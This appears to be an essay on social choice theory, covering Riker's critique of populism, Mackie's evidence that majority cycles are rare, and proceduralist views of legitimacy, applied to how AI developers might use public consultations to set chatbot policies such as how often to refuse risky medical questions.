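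Much of the argument rests on how little an observer can learn from the result of a vote. Someone who hears only that coffee beat beer by 56 to 45 cannot tell whether the theologians ranked the drinks honestly. Real elections usually reveal even less. In the final round of Romania's 2009 presidential election, Basescu beat Geoana by 50.33% to 49.66%, and the official count gave no sign of a cycle. But Kurrild-Klitgaard recounts that Warren Smith later examined polls that had matched the leading candidates in pairs. The polls suggested that majorities preferred Antonescu, who had gone out in the first round, to Basescu, Basescu to Geoana, and Geoana to Antonescu. Smith put the probability of at least one cycle above 99%.

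Riker concluded that manipulated outcomes mean nothing, and that "unmanipulated outcomes are meaningless because they cannot be distinguished from manipulated ones". The economist Bryan Caplan quotes the passage in *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy*, published on Bet On It. If votes reveal no popular will, a government has none to obey, so populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty".

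Riker often called voting results arbitrary. Dowding explains that Riker meant a result need not reflect what the voters sincerely prefer, not that it is random or unpredictable. The organizer of the reception could have predicted the victory for beer, and it would still have been arbitrary in this sense.

Before Riker, the economist Joseph Schumpeter attacked the idea of a popular will by arguing that individuals' political opinions were incoherent. Riker's argument, as Ingham notes, works even if everyone has fully formed and rational opinions. People whose answers shift with the wording of a question, like those in the Pew surveys, would only add to the problem.

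### What Riker kept

Riker still valued elections as "an intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto" on officials. Voters can remove someone from office without agreeing on why, and without the result expressing any shared view about policy. Officials know this, so they have a reason to behave. According to Dowding, Riker thought the threat of removal reduced the dangers of oppression and inefficiency.

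Riker thought this was enough partly because he valued democracy mainly as a protection against tyranny. He believed that rulers are harder to restrain when they think they are carrying out the people's will. Lemieux quotes him as saying that populism reinforces "the normal arrogance of rulers with a built-in justification for tyranny". Riker relied on two-chamber legislatures and decentralization as well as elections, and in a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2013), he called constitutional limits the main defense against populist excesses.

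This view gives little support to asking the public to decide policy. Riker objected to a proposal for citizens' grand juries that would instruct members of Congress, and he worried that citizens would one day listen to a debate and then vote by push button. Both schemes resemble OpenAI's and Anthropic's consultations more than an election does, because they ask people what the rules should be rather than who should hold office.

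### The senator's rider

Riker collected historical cases to show that manipulation was common in practice. One concerns the US Senate, whose members were chosen by state legislatures until the 17th Amendment introduced direct election in 1913. In Riker's account, most senators would have accepted direct election in 1902. Then Senator Chauncey Depew of New York added a rider on voting rights. Southern supporters of direct election opposed federal protection for Black voters, so the rider divided the reformers. Riker claimed that this created a cycle: the Senate preferred direct election to the existing system, direct election with the rider to direct election without it, and the existing system to direct election with the rider. The proposal then made no progress for nine years.

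The political theorist Gerry Mackie (2003) re-examined the record in *Assuming irrational actors* and found no cycle. Early in 1911 the amendment failed because neither version, with a voting-rights rider or without one, had enough votes. It passed the Senate later that year because newly arrived senators supported it. This explanation is plausible because constitutional amendments need a two-thirds vote, so a little over a third of the Senate could block both versions without a cycle among majorities. Mackie counts 11 errors of fact and interpretation in Riker's account.

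Mackie infers from the absence of a cycle in 1911 that there was none in 1902 either. This inference is less secure because the Senate's membership changed in between. But Riker claimed that the cycle blocked reform for the whole nine years, and the evidence from 1911 counts directly against that. Congress was still divided over race in 1911. The National Archives' *Substitute Amendment to House Joint Resolution 39, May 15, 1911*, records that the House had passed a version meant to stop the federal government from intervening against racial discrimination in Senate elections. The Senate narrowly voted to replace it with a version without this clause, and then passed the amendment. So a divisive choice between two versions did not stop the reform once it had enough supporters.

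Riker's account of a 1956 bill to fund school construction has a similar problem. The House amended the bill to forbid segregation in areas receiving the money, and the amended bill failed. Riker first suggested either a cycle or strategic voting by opponents of school aid, who could have backed the amendment to kill the bill. He later dropped the cycle. But he still had to explain why members who wanted both aid and desegregation had not voted against the amendment to save the aid, and he said their constituents would not have stood for it. Mackie points out that when the same issues came to a vote in 1957, the same members did vote strategically against desegregation.

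Dowding, who defends much of Riker's theory, considers this historical work the finest part of Mackie's book, but he objects that Mackie left out a clear case of successful manipulation. In the 1970s Charles Plott and Michael Levine designed an agenda for a flying club that was deciding which planes to buy, and steered the members to the result the two men wanted. Mackie set the case aside as distasteful. Dowding thinks this is a poor reason, especially because the case shows how much a manipulator gains from knowing more than everyone else.

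Members of the public in a developer's consultation seem more like the flying club's members than like senators. Senators know the rules, can propose their own options, and expect their opponents to try to manipulate the vote. A person ranking four chatbot responses doesn't know what other responses the researchers could have offered. Mackie's history is therefore good evidence against Riker's claims about legislatures, but weaker evidence that a consultation would be safe from the same methods.

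### Whether possible manipulation makes a result meaningless

Caplan, writing in Bet On It, accuses Riker of treating a hypothetical possibility as reality. Dowding compares the apparent fallacy to the reasoning of a husband who misses one of his wife's remarks and concludes that he can never know what she is telling him. Riker sometimes wrote more carefully. In one passage that Kurrild-Klitgaard quotes, he says only that the social choice *sometimes* depends as much on the method as on what people want, and that we usually can't tell when.

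The careful version gives a reason to doubt any single result, but it doesn't make results meaningless. Suppose somebody manipulates one vote in ten and nobody can tell which. A person who reads each result as honest will still be right nine times in ten. The conclusion that results mean nothing follows only if at least half of them are manipulated. Riker did say that manipulation was frequent, not just possible, but his evidence was largely historical cases, which Mackie disputes.

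Riker's cases are also in tension with his claim that preferences are hidden. A manipulator needs a good idea of what people want, and so does a historian who says that manipulation changed the result. If nobody can find out what senators preferred in 1902, Riker can't know that Depew created a cycle. Mackie (2003), in *Plebiscitarianism against democracy*, says that Riker's argument depends at every point on this claim about hidden preferences, and that most commentators have missed how central it is.

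Dowding thinks Riker was right on a narrower point, that no single way of combining rankings yields *the* will of the people. In the drinks example, many readers will feel that the theologians should get something they can drink. Yet the points system favors them with six drinks on the menu and not with ten, though they object to alcohol just as strongly in both cases. Rankings don't record how much something matters to a person, so readers' sympathy for the theologians must come from something other than the count. This is a reason to distrust anyone who presents a total as the general will, but the total may still contain a lot of information about what the nine people like.

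### Whether the argument defeats Riker's own veto

In *Democracy and Social Choice* (1986), Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn objected that Riker's argument may undermine his own theory. A veto protects people only if officials who behave badly are more likely to lose their jobs. If election results don't reliably reflect what voters think, they don't reliably reflect what voters think of officials either. Officials who expect to be removed or kept on regardless of their conduct have no reason to behave well. Mackie likewise says that Riker's liberalism amounts to the random removal of officials.

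Dowding replies on Riker's behalf that "arbitrary" never meant random. Good politicians will sometimes lose to bad ones, but the voters' veto works as long as bad conduct makes removal more likely. This seems right, but Riker must then give up the strong version of his claim, that all results are meaningless. If results follow voters' disapproval closely enough to frighten officials, they carry some information about what voters want.

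Riker could say that a verdict on one official is easier to interpret than a verdict on policy, because a yes-or-no vote can't produce a cycle. But most elections aren't yes-or-no votes on one official. In 2009, Romania's sitting president, Basescu, kept his office although polls suggested that majorities would have preferred either of two candidates eliminated in the first round.

Ingham makes a different objection to the veto, which is that Riker's definition requires only that voters be able to remove officials. An election would meet this requirement even if somebody rolled 100 fair dice after the vote and the incumbent lost only if a challenger won a majority *and* every die came up six. Even an incumbent whom most voters reject would then have a 1 in 6 to the power of 100 chance of losing, and that power is a number with 78 digits. Voters could still remove incumbents, but no incumbent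 would need to think about the voters.

The obvious repair is to require that any majority be able to guarantee an incumbent's removal. This rules out the dice rule. Dowding's version does too, because an incumbent's conduct makes no appreciable difference to their chances under that rule. But Ingham has a second example that challenges the repaired definition. Suppose that anyone may run for office but only members of a privileged class do, and that they all agree on policies most people dislike. A majority can remove any official it wants, but the replacement will support the same policies. This looks like a failure of democracy, but explaining why requires saying that policy ignores what citizens want, a phrase Riker had declared meaningless.

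Radcliff (1993), in *Liberalism, Populism, and Collective Choice*, gives a related reason for finding the defense unsatisfying. It depends on the hope that cycles are uncommon, which is awkward for Riker because his attack on populism relies mostly on their being common. Ingham goes further and argues that giving up on a popular will does less damage to direct decisions by citizens than to government by elected officials.

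### What a developer could still say

In Riker's view, if the result of a consultation on AI behavior depends on the options offered, a developer's claim that "the public wants this" is meaningless, because there is no public wish for it to describe. The strong version of his view extends this to any consultation whose result *might* have changed with other options, which includes nearly every consultation that has not been checked for robustness.

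His fallback does not apply here either, because the people who ranked responses for OpenAI could not remove anyone at OpenAI. They can stop using its products, but Dowding argues that purchases are no better than votes at revealing what people want. Someone who buys a pint of beer instead of a bottle of champagne shows a preference given the prices and what the shop sells. Similarly, someone who keeps using a chatbot may only prefer it to the few others on offer.

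A robustness check answers much of the worry about hidden preferences. Riker had in mind observers who see little more than the official result. A developer with everyone's complete rankings can see much more, and so can outsiders if the developer releases the data. In the drinks example, such a check would show that beer wins every head-to-head vote and that the points winner depends on how many spirits are on the menu. When a result stays the same through a serious set of checks, nobody can dismiss it on the grounds that stable and unstable results look alike.

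The check can't detect insincere rankings, because a strategic list like the theologians' looks the same as a sincere one. This is probably a small problem in a large consultation. Lemieux reports that Riker himself thought strategic voting unlikely outside small groups. One participant among a thousand doesn't know how the others will answer or how the company will count the answers, and so would have little idea which false ranking would help.

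Missing options are a bigger problem. Dowding defends Riker by pointing out that people's full preferences cover every possible option, while a ballot covers only a few. Using more menus narrows this gap but doesn't close it. It also matters who picks the menus. The organizer of the reception could check his result with a second menu of beer, coffee and different spirits, and beer might well win again. Likewise, a check that the developer designs alone gives little protection if the developer wants a particular answer.

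Riker's case is strongest when the result fails the check because majority preferences form a cycle, but even then the consultation produces some facts. In the chatbot example, a developer could truthfully report that 68 people in 100 prefer an answer with warnings to no answer, but not that the public wants warnings, because 67 in 100 prefer the full answer without them.

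## The view that a majority preference usually exists

Riker's argument matters much less if majority cycles are rare, as Mackie (2009) argues in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*. He holds that cycles among large numbers of voters either don't occur or involve options so similar that the choice between them hardly matters. He also argues that common voting rules disagree in invented examples but mostly give similar results with real voters, and that these results stay near the center of opinion. If he is right, a majority preference exists in most consultations, and a result that depends on the options offered usually means that the developer looked for that preference in the wrong way.

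### Equality and centrality

Mackie argues that a democratic voting rule should satisfy equality and centrality. Equality means the rule gives each person's view the same weight, and centrality means it picks an option as close as feasible to what the largest number of people would choose. He thinks people would want both if they did not know which voter they would turn out to be.

He says "centrality" and not "majority" because, with three or more options, sensible extensions of majority rule can disagree. In terms of the chatbot that gets a risky medical question, his example looks like this:

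- 51 people rank answering fully (A) first, answering with warnings (B) second and declining (C) third.
- 35 people rank B first, C second and A third.
- 14 people rank C first, B second and A third.

Option A beats both B and C head to head by 51 to 49. But the Borda count gives B 135 points, A 102 and C 63, because everyone ranks B first or second while 49 people rank A last.

Mackie accepts either method, and therefore either winner. Both methods rule out C. He compares this to a plurality election with two leading candidates who are almost tied and two fringe candidates with a few votes each. A counting error that elected the wrong leading candidate would be disappointing, but a rule that elected a fringe candidate would be outrageous.

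This standard is more forgiving than Riker's. Riker took disagreement between reasonable voting rules as evidence that there was no popular will, whereas Mackie cares how far apart the results are. But centrality doesn't decide between A and B, so the developer has to. The Borda result also depends on which options are offered. If the developer deletes C, A wins by 51 points to 49, so a developer who wants warnings has a reason to keep C (declining) as an option even though it can't win.

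### How often cycles occur

For decades, theorists estimated how often cycles occur by assuming an "impartial culture", a population in which every possible ranking is equally common. Kurrild-Klitgaard reports that, under this assumption, the probability of a cycle soon approaches certainty as the numbers of voters and options grow. Riker relied on these estimates.

Regenwetter, Grofman and colleagues (2008), in *Behavioural social choice*, explain why results that assume an impartial culture mislead. In an impartial culture, every pair of options is exactly tied in the population. A sample with an odd number of voters cannot reproduce a tie, so chance decides each pair, and sometimes the results form a cycle. If the population leans even slightly toward one option in each pair, a large enough sample will detect those leanings. Cycles then become rarer as the sample grows, unless the leanings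 themselves form a cycle.

Regenwetter and colleagues found almost no evidence of cycles in real surveys and ballots. One of the earlier studies, *Approval Voting, Borda Winners, and Condorcet Winners*, used a statistical model to reconstruct possible rankings from ballots on which voters had marked only the candidates they approved of. Six of the seven elections analyzed had no cycle.

Ranked ballots don't require this kind of reconstruction, and researchers now have far more of them. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) counted how often no candidate beat every rival head to head.

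| Ballots | Number of elections or polls | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 2 |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 14 |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 0 |
| Polls on a free online voting service | 22,309 | about 26% |

Fewer than 1% of the elections lacked a Condorcet winner, compared with 26% of the online polls. But most of the polls were small, and those with a winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options. Exact ties are common with so few voters, and a tie, like a cycle, can prevent any option from beating all the others, so the 26% probably includes many polls without a cycle. Still, a developer who asks a few dozen people to rank a long list is less likely to find a Condorcet winner than a Scottish council election is to have one.

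The two American cycles were also fragile. In a 2021 Minneapolis council race with about 10,000 voters, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73 votes, Worlobah beat Arab by 15, and Arab beat Gordon by 225. If eight people who preferred Worlobah to Arab had ranked those two the other way, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. In a 2022 school board race in Oakland, the smallest margin in the cycle was 46 votes. The majorities in the original chatbot example were about two to one, so a much larger share of voters would have to change their rankings to break that cycle than either of these.

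National elections rarely use ranked ballots, so Barbaro and Kurella's *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (2025) uses surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries. People had rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and the researchers converted the ratings into rankings. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle. Of the 41 presidential elections, only Peru's in 2011 had one, and it disappeared when the researchers weighted the sample to correct for underrepresented groups of voters.

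Even close races seldom came near a cycle. In the Dutch survey from 2017, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by only 15 people, and the VVD beat the Greens by only eight. A cycle would appear if both results flipped, or if both held and the Greens overtook D66, which had narrowly beaten them. Barbaro and Kurella explain that a double flip is unlikely because only one ranking helps to flip both results: Greens first, VVD second and D66 third. Just 50 of the 938 respondents had that ranking. Most other changes of opinion would either help to flip only one result or work against the cycle. Despite the narrow margins, their statistical tests supported the existence of a Condorcet winner.

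Cycles do sometimes occur in large groups, as one likely did in Romania. *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2001) reports another in a poll about whom Danish voters wanted as prime minister. But the evidence is strongly against Riker's belief that cycles are nearly universal, at least when people choose among a short list of parties or candidates.

### What counts as a majority

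Desai and Kalandrakis (2022), in *The Core of the Party System*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion using data from the same international survey program. They ruled out a Condorcet winner in 113 of 196 surveys and could not rule one out in the other 83. In the published version, Kalandrakis and Desai (2025) put the share of surveys with a Condorcet winner at 13.8%, with an upper limit of 42.3%.

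Much of the gap probably comes from people who like two parties equally. Barbaro and Kurella compare the number who prefer one party with the number who prefer the other, and ignore the rest. Desai and Kalandrakis count a party as the winner only if a majority of all voters strictly prefer it. In the Dutch survey, 342 people preferred D66 to the VVD and 327 preferred the VVD, so D66 won the comparison even though only 36% of respondents preferred it. Desai and Kalandrakis also found that every survey had at least one party that might be unbeaten, meaning that no majority strictly preferred a rival.

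This difference matters to a developer because many people may find two chatbot responses, A and B, about equally good. The developer could then truthfully say that more people prefer A to B than B to A, but not that most people prefer A.

Sampling can mislead a developer even when there is no cycle. In the German survey from 2013, 799 people rated the Christian Democrats above the Social Democrats and 772 did the reverse. When Barbaro and Kurella repeatedly drew new samples from these respondents, the Social Democrats won about a quarter of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude in their book *Behavioral Social Choice* that misjudging the majority from a sample is a far greater threat to democratic decisions than cycles are. Before attributing a changed result to the menu, a developer should check whether a new sample alone could have caused it.

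### Whether voting rules agree

Mackie's second claim, that voting rules mostly agree, is well supported for rules that use complete rankings. In Barbaro and Kurella's surveys, 93.4% of Borda winners were also Condorcet winners. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) compared five versions of the Borda count on 421 American elections and found that they nearly always agreed with each other. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those votes, almost always elects the Condorcet winner, according to *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023).

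Even when a majority preference exists, a voting method can fail to select it. In Alaska's special congressional election of August 2022, Nick Begich would have beaten either of his main rivals head to head, but he had the fewest first-choice votes of the three, so instant-runoff voting eliminated him and Mary Peltola won.

In *Majority Lost*, Capozza, Durante and George linked constituency results in 96 countries to measures of the parties' ideology. They estimate that the Condorcet winner loses 20–30% of multiparty elections, and that in roughly 10% the elected candidate would lose to every rival head to head. These failures are most common under plurality rule. The estimates infer voters' preferences from the parties' positions, but Barbaro and Kurella found a specific case in their surveys. Vicente Fox won Mexico's 2000 presidential election with the most votes, although the survey suggested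 that he would have lost to each of his main rivals one on one.

A majority preference usually exists in elections, as Mackie claims, but a developer who asks only for people's favorite option may well miss it.

### What groups choose when nothing beats everything

Even when there is no Condorcet winner, some options are clearly worse than others. One option covers another if it beats that option and every option that option beats. The uncovered set consists of the options that no other option covers.

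In the chatbot example with a cycle, the fourth option, D, was a full answer after a long advertisement. D beats only B. A beats D and B, so A covers D. No option covers A, B or C, so these three form the uncovered set.

The political scientist Nicholas Miller proposed the uncovered set in 1980 as a way to predict what groups will choose when their members vote strategically. In the example, honest votes led the group from A through C and B to D. If the voters had known the whole agenda, they would have seen in the second vote that choosing B over C meant ending up with D. Since 65 of the 100 prefer C to D, the group would have kept C.

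Mackie calls strategic voting a benefit because it keeps results away from the extremes. People in a consultation can't vote strategically, since they don't know the agenda. But a developer who has their complete rankings can still keep results away from the extremes by discarding every covered option.

How much this narrows the choice depends on how people's opinions are distributed. Mackie reports that if opinions on each dimension cluster around the middle, the uncovered set shrinks as the group grows beyond about nine people, and in a group of 435 it is practically a single point. If opinions are polarized, the set can be much larger.

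Researchers have also studied how small committees choose policies in the laboratory. They assigned each member an ideal point in a space of possible policies and paid members more the closer the majority's decision came to their own point. The committees generally chose something near the center, although theorists had once called such spaces "chaotic". When William Bianco and colleagues reanalyzed these experiments in 2006, they found that 93% of the decisions fell within the uncovered set, as predicted.

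This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because in some experiments the uncovered set was so large that a committee's choice could easily fall inside it. The researchers had placed the members' ideal points roughly in a circle with nobody in the middle, which Mackie considers unrealistic. But the committees also tended to choose policies closer to the center of the uncovered set than to its edge, which the theory didn't predict and Bianco and colleagues couldn't explain.

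### Static and dynamic cycles

Mackie thinks the laboratory results show that theorems like McKelvey's make false predictions. Ingham replies that Mackie has confused two kinds of cycle. In a dynamic cycle, a group replaces one policy with a second, the second with a third, and eventually returns to the first. A static cycle is a pattern in people's preferences, like the one in the chatbot example, and a group can have one without ever changing its policy.

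The theorems concern preferences and don't predict how a group will behave. The experimenters created situations without a Condorcet winner to see what committees would do. The committees still reached decisions, but a majority of members would have preferred another option to whatever their committee chose.

Most consultations happen only once, so there are no repeated votes in which the public's choice could visibly cycle among the options. A developer who gets one clear result from one set of options can't tell from it whether there is a static cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

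Ingham also argues that the reassuring evidence comes from the wrong kind of choice. Regenwetter and colleagues studied short lists of options, but governments often choose from a continuous range. If the options lie along a single dimension, such as the rate of a tax, a Condorcet winner is easy to find. Suppose each person has one ideal rate and likes other rates less the further they are from it in either direction. These preferences are called single-peaked, and they ensure that the median person's ideal rate beats or ties every other rate in a majority vote.

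With more dimensions, the same taste for compromise has nearly the opposite effect. Ingham's example is a legislature that divides a budget among three categories. A member might like an even split between the first two, (0.5, 0.5, 0), at least as much as giving everything to the third, (0, 0, 1). If the member's preferences are single-peaked, the member then likes the compromise (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) better than giving everything to the third. If all members have preferences like this, a Condorcet winner almost never exists, as in the spaces that McKelvey analyzed. Where one exists, an arbitrarily small change in members' preferences can eliminate it.

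This happens because members can trade. Suppose three people each want as much of the budget as possible for a different category. If they split it evenly, two of them can do better by taking half each and leaving the third nothing. The third can then offer one of those two 60% and keep 40%. Whatever the division, two of them can find another they both prefer. Some legislatures settle such disputes by giving everyone a share, which Mackie suggests may reflect a concern for fairness. But a majority could still gain by breaking the agreement.

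Ingham is right that the experiments and the election surveys don't refute this. But the absence of a Condorcet winner may matter little if the options that beat the current policy are very similar to it. Mackie describes five voters arranged like the dots on a die. Suppose their positions show how much detail they want a chatbot to give and how strongly they want it to warn. The policy in the middle is a Condorcet winner, because any move away from it is worse for at least three voters, the one in the middle and at least one from each pair of opposite corners.

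If one of the corner people comes to want slightly weaker warnings, the corners no longer balance exactly, and three of the five people would prefer some other policy to the one in the middle. There is then no Condorcet winner, as Ingham says. But every policy that beats the middle one is close to it, so the majority has only a small complaint. In the budget example, by contrast, the three people have nothing close to a shared center, and a majority can shut someone out entirely.

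### One dial or many principles

How readily a chatbot refuses risky requests seems to be a choice along a single dimension. Suppose the settings run from 0, never refuse, to 10, refuse whenever there is any risk. Each person prefers settings closer to their ideal, and the median person wants 4. If the menu offers 0, 5 and 10, then 5 wins every head-to-head vote. If it offers 0, 3 and 10, then 3 wins. The results differ only because neither menu included 4, which a majority would have supported against any other setting.

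In a case like this, a failed robustness check points to a problem the developer can fix. The menu may have lacked a setting near the median, the voting rule may have split the majority's vote, or the wording may have changed people's answers. The majority preference could still exist in all three cases.

But options that seem to lie on a single scale don't guarantee single-peaked preferences. The three options in the original cycle seem to run from permissive to cautious, but 32 people ranked the middle one last because they worried about false reassurance, which is a separate concern from how cautious the chatbot is. A few such rankings need not produce a cycle. In the Dutch survey, fewer than 20% of people ranked D66 last among the three parties, about 80% had single-peaked rankings, and there was no cycle. A developer can therefore roughly check whether preferences are single-peaked by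 counting how many people rank the middle option last.

A whole set of principles is more like Ingham's budget. Suppose the public divides into three equal groups. The first wants the chatbot always to cite sources, the second to define technical terms, and the third to recommend a human expert. Each group gains three points of satisfaction from its own rule and loses one point for each of the other two rules, which it finds annoying.

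| Rules adopted | Sources group | Definitions group | Experts group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sources and definitions | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Sources only | +3 | −1 | −1 |

If the developer asks about each rule separately, two-thirds of people reject each one, and the chatbot gets none. But two-thirds prefer the first two rules together to no rules, two-thirds prefer the sources rule alone to both rules, and two-thirds prefer no rules to the sources rule alone. These large majorities form a cycle, although everyone has a clear view about every rule. A consultation that asks people to approve or reject principles one at a time would not reveal the cycle.

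There is little direct evidence about how many dimensions people use when they judge AI behavior. Even two responses to the same prompt can differ in detail, tone and caution, so people probably seldom judge on a single dimension. But judging on several dimensions doesn't always produce a cycle when there are few options. Barbaro and Kurella found that voters' ratings of parties usually reflected two or three underlying dimensions, yet the surveys had almost no cycles. They attribute this largely to voters preferring parties close to them on a left–right scale. People may have no equally familiar scale for comparing sets of rules for a chatbot.

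A clear winner among a few options can also lose to an option that wasn't offered. Desai and Kalandrakis illustrate this with five voters and four parties in a two-dimensional space. One party beats the other three, and would still do so if any party or voter moved slightly. But a fifth party, at a point where no party stands, would beat it. Similarly, a developer who offers the public four complete sets of principles might find a Condorcet winner that would still win if any rival were removed, and a majority might still prefer a fifth set that nobody wrote.

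When the options vary in many ways, different menus may produce different winners because no majority preference exists, in which case rewriting the menu won't produce one. The developer should still compare the winning sets of principles. If they agree on 17 of 20 points, the developer has reason to doubt the public's support for the other three, but much less reason to doubt its support for the 17.

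## The view that a fair procedure gives authority to whatever it produces

Riker and Mackie disagree about whether votes reveal what a majority wants, but both think the answer matters a lot. Proceduralists think it matters much less, because in their view a decision's authority comes from the fairness of the process that produced it, not from its content. If proceduralists are right, a chatbot policy that wins a fair vote could have authority even though a different set of options would have produced a different policy.

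### One decision among people who disagree

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron starts from what he calls the circumstances of politics. In *The Circumstances of Politics*, Latham-Gambi explains that these are the need people in modern societies feel for a common course of action and their disagreement about what it should be. The 100 people in the chatbot example are in this position only if the chatbot has to treat everyone's risky medical questions alike. If each user could choose a setting, they would have much less to decide together.

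Waldron then asks what anyone can say to the people who lose the vote. Suppose answering fully (A) beats answering with warnings (B) by 67 to 33. A woman among the 33 has heard the arguments for A and still reasonably disagrees, so the developer can't expect to persuade her that A is right. But it can tell her that her vote counted for as much as it could without counting for more than anyone else's. Waldron thinks that counting her vote this way respects her. *Democracy and Disagreement* (Eisgruber 2002) quotes Waldron calling majority decision "a respectful procedure" and denying that it is only a technical device for getting things done.

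The developer's answer doesn't mention a popular will, so Riker's argument doesn't refute it. Waldron treats legitimacy as partly comparative, so defenders of a procedure have to show that it was fairer than the available alternatives that might have produced a different result. If the developer can show this, the woman can't defeat the result just by naming a menu on which declining (C) would have beaten A. She would also need some reason to think that menu was fairer.

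In *A Majority in the Lifeboat* (2010), Waldron bases the case for majority voting on Kenneth May's theorem. He adds in a footnote that Arrow's problems affect most other decision procedures too, and that they don't reduce the moral importance of May's result. This is a good answer to someone who wants to replace voting. But the theorem covers only one pair of options at a time, and equal respect doesn't determine which pair the developer should offer.

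The developer could also let people vote on the procedure. Waldron discusses a similar idea in reply to the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined an overcrowded lifeboat from which one passenger must go overboard. Dworkin thought drawing lots would be fairer than voting on whom to sacrifice, because friendships and grudges would decide the vote. Waldron agrees, but he thinks the passengers could properly vote on which *principle* to use, such as drawing lots or choosing someone too ill to survive anyway. Dworkin objected that a majority vote can't settle whether majority votes should be decisive. Waldron replied that the objection doesn't apply when majority voting isn't one of the principles on offer.

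A chatbot policy is a general rule, so a vote on it resembles the passengers' vote on a principle more than a vote on whom to drown. But voting on the procedure doesn't resolve a cycle. Since each order of voting leads to a different winner, people who foresee this will favor the order that leads to the option they like, and the vote on procedures will have the same cycle as the vote on policies.

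Jeremy Waldron thinks that reasonable people disagree about justice and nearly everything else in politics, so nobody may impose a view of justice that others reasonably reject. In *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, the philosopher David Estlund (2000) replies that reasonable people might reject majority rule too, and that if every reasonable objection works as a veto, no procedure has any authority. His solution is to count some sincere objections as unreasonable, perhaps including objections to fair voting itself. He adds that an abstract principle justifies no actual power unless some practical way of carrying it out is also beyond reasonable objection. A developer would therefore have to defend the particular options it offers as well as the general idea of letting people vote.

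### Treating people as equals

The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that institutions should treat people as equals in a way they can see for themselves. People disagree about what would serve everyone's interests equally, and they tend to favor their own. If one person imposes a personal view of equal treatment, the others have reason to think their interests and judgments count for less. Everyone can recognize an equal vote as equal treatment, even those who dislike the result. Christiano thinks that someone who ignores the result because it seems mistaken puts their own judgment above everyone else's.

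Christiano's argument doesn't depend on the idea of a popular will, which Riker attacked. In an earlier essay, *Political Equality*, he calls social choice theory "unhelpful at best" if its purpose is to define a common will, though he thinks its tools are useful for analyzing equality. So it shouldn't trouble him that another option could have won, unless that was because the procedure treated some people as less than equal.

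*Which Majority Should Rule?* (Wodak 2024) gives an example of such inequality. Fifty-five voters live in five districts of 11. Blue has 37 supporters: all 22 voters in two districts and five voters in each of the other three. Red has only 18 supporters, but it wins three districts by six votes to five and so wins the election. Blue's supporters can object that their votes did less than Red's because of where they lived, not just that another way of counting would have changed the winner. A developer could create the same problem by surveying 19 countries and giving each country one vote.

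Changing the options doesn't necessarily create this kind of inequality. If the developer counts everyone's rankings by the same rule, the fact that adding another option would have changed the winner doesn't by itself show that anyone counted for less.

Niko Kolodny (2014), in *Rule Over None II*, goes further in separating democracy from preferences. He thinks democracy matters because it is part of a society in which people relate to each other as equals, not because it gives people what they want. If C had won instead of A, different people would have gotten their way, but they would have had no more power over the others than A's supporters did. Both results could therefore be equally acceptable by Kolodny's standard.

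Showing that people should obey the result takes a further step. In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, Viehoff argues that people can't achieve a certain kind of equality without a shared authority, and that the value of this equality gives them a duty to obey some laws because an egalitarian procedure produced them. They have this duty even if such a procedure could have produced different laws.

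These arguments are about political communities and apply only partly to a company's consultation. Participants may have equal votes, but the company still has more power than all of them because it can set the result aside.

In *Authority, Equality and Democracy*, Marmor (2003) defends a more modest role for fairness. He imagines a father who decides to take his teenage daughter skiing. The decision is good because she will enjoy it and learn something useful, but she can reasonably complain that he never asked her. Marmor concludes that a public authority's legitimacy depends on making decisions that are sound and making them fairly. He concedes that it would normally be irrational to refuse to follow a sound decision just because the procedure was unfair. Fairness may matter more when the decision is mistaken, since it might give people a reason to follow a decision they couldn't justify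 on its merits.

Marmor bases fairness on respect for people's autonomy, but he recognizes that autonomy matters most where choosing for oneself is more important than choosing correctly, and that many political questions aren't like that. Choosing correctly is probably more important for a rule about dangerous drug combinations, because a wrong answer can kill someone. The appeal to autonomy suits a rule about how formal the chatbot should sound much better. The procedural argument may therefore give public input more authority on some chatbot policies than on others, even if the votes are equally fair.

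### Whether a coin flip would be just as fair

A developer could also choose between A and B by flipping a coin, which would treat everybody alike. But Estlund notes that Waldron himself says nobody thinks this is an appropriate way to make political decisions. Estlund concludes that authority can't come from fairness alone.

Waldron anticipated this objection and considered a lottery that picks one person at random and adopts that person's view. He replied that a majority vote gives each person a greater chance of determining the outcome. Estlund checked the arithmetic by treating a vote as decisive when everyone else's votes are tied. If the others are equally likely to vote either way, the chance of a tie is the number of ways they can split evenly divided by the total number of ways they can vote. With 1,001 voters, this is about 1 in 40, compared with 1 in 1,001 in the lottery.

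The advantage Waldron claims for voting depends heavily on assuming that opinion is evenly balanced, which is similar to the unrealistic assumption that once made majority cycles look common. If each of the other voters has a 55% chance of favoring A, the chance of a tie falls to about 1 in 6,000, and a lottery makes each person six times as likely to decide the matter. If the developer has no idea how opinion leans, and treats every level of support from 0% to 100% as equally likely, voting and the lottery give each person exactly the same chance. So even if people should have the greatest equal chance of being decisive, it doesn't follow that they should vote.

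Estlund accepts the arithmetic but doubts that it bears on fairness. When a coin flip decides, nobody has any chance of being decisive, but everyone's chance is equal. He also points out that maximizing each voter's chance would favor very small groups. With evenly balanced opinion, someone in a group of 101 has about an 8% chance of casting the deciding vote, roughly three times the chance of someone in a group of 1,001. Maximizing that chance would have meant OpenAI consulting a tenth as many people, which seems a strange thing to recommend.

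A better reply to Estlund is that the result of a coin flip doesn't depend on what people think. Waldron says that a person's voice should count, and should count in favor of the judgment they have formed. Suppose someone spends an hour ranking chatbot responses and then learns that the developer decided by flipping a coin. They have a complaint, even though the coin flip treated all the participants alike, because the developer asked for their judgment and then disregarded it.

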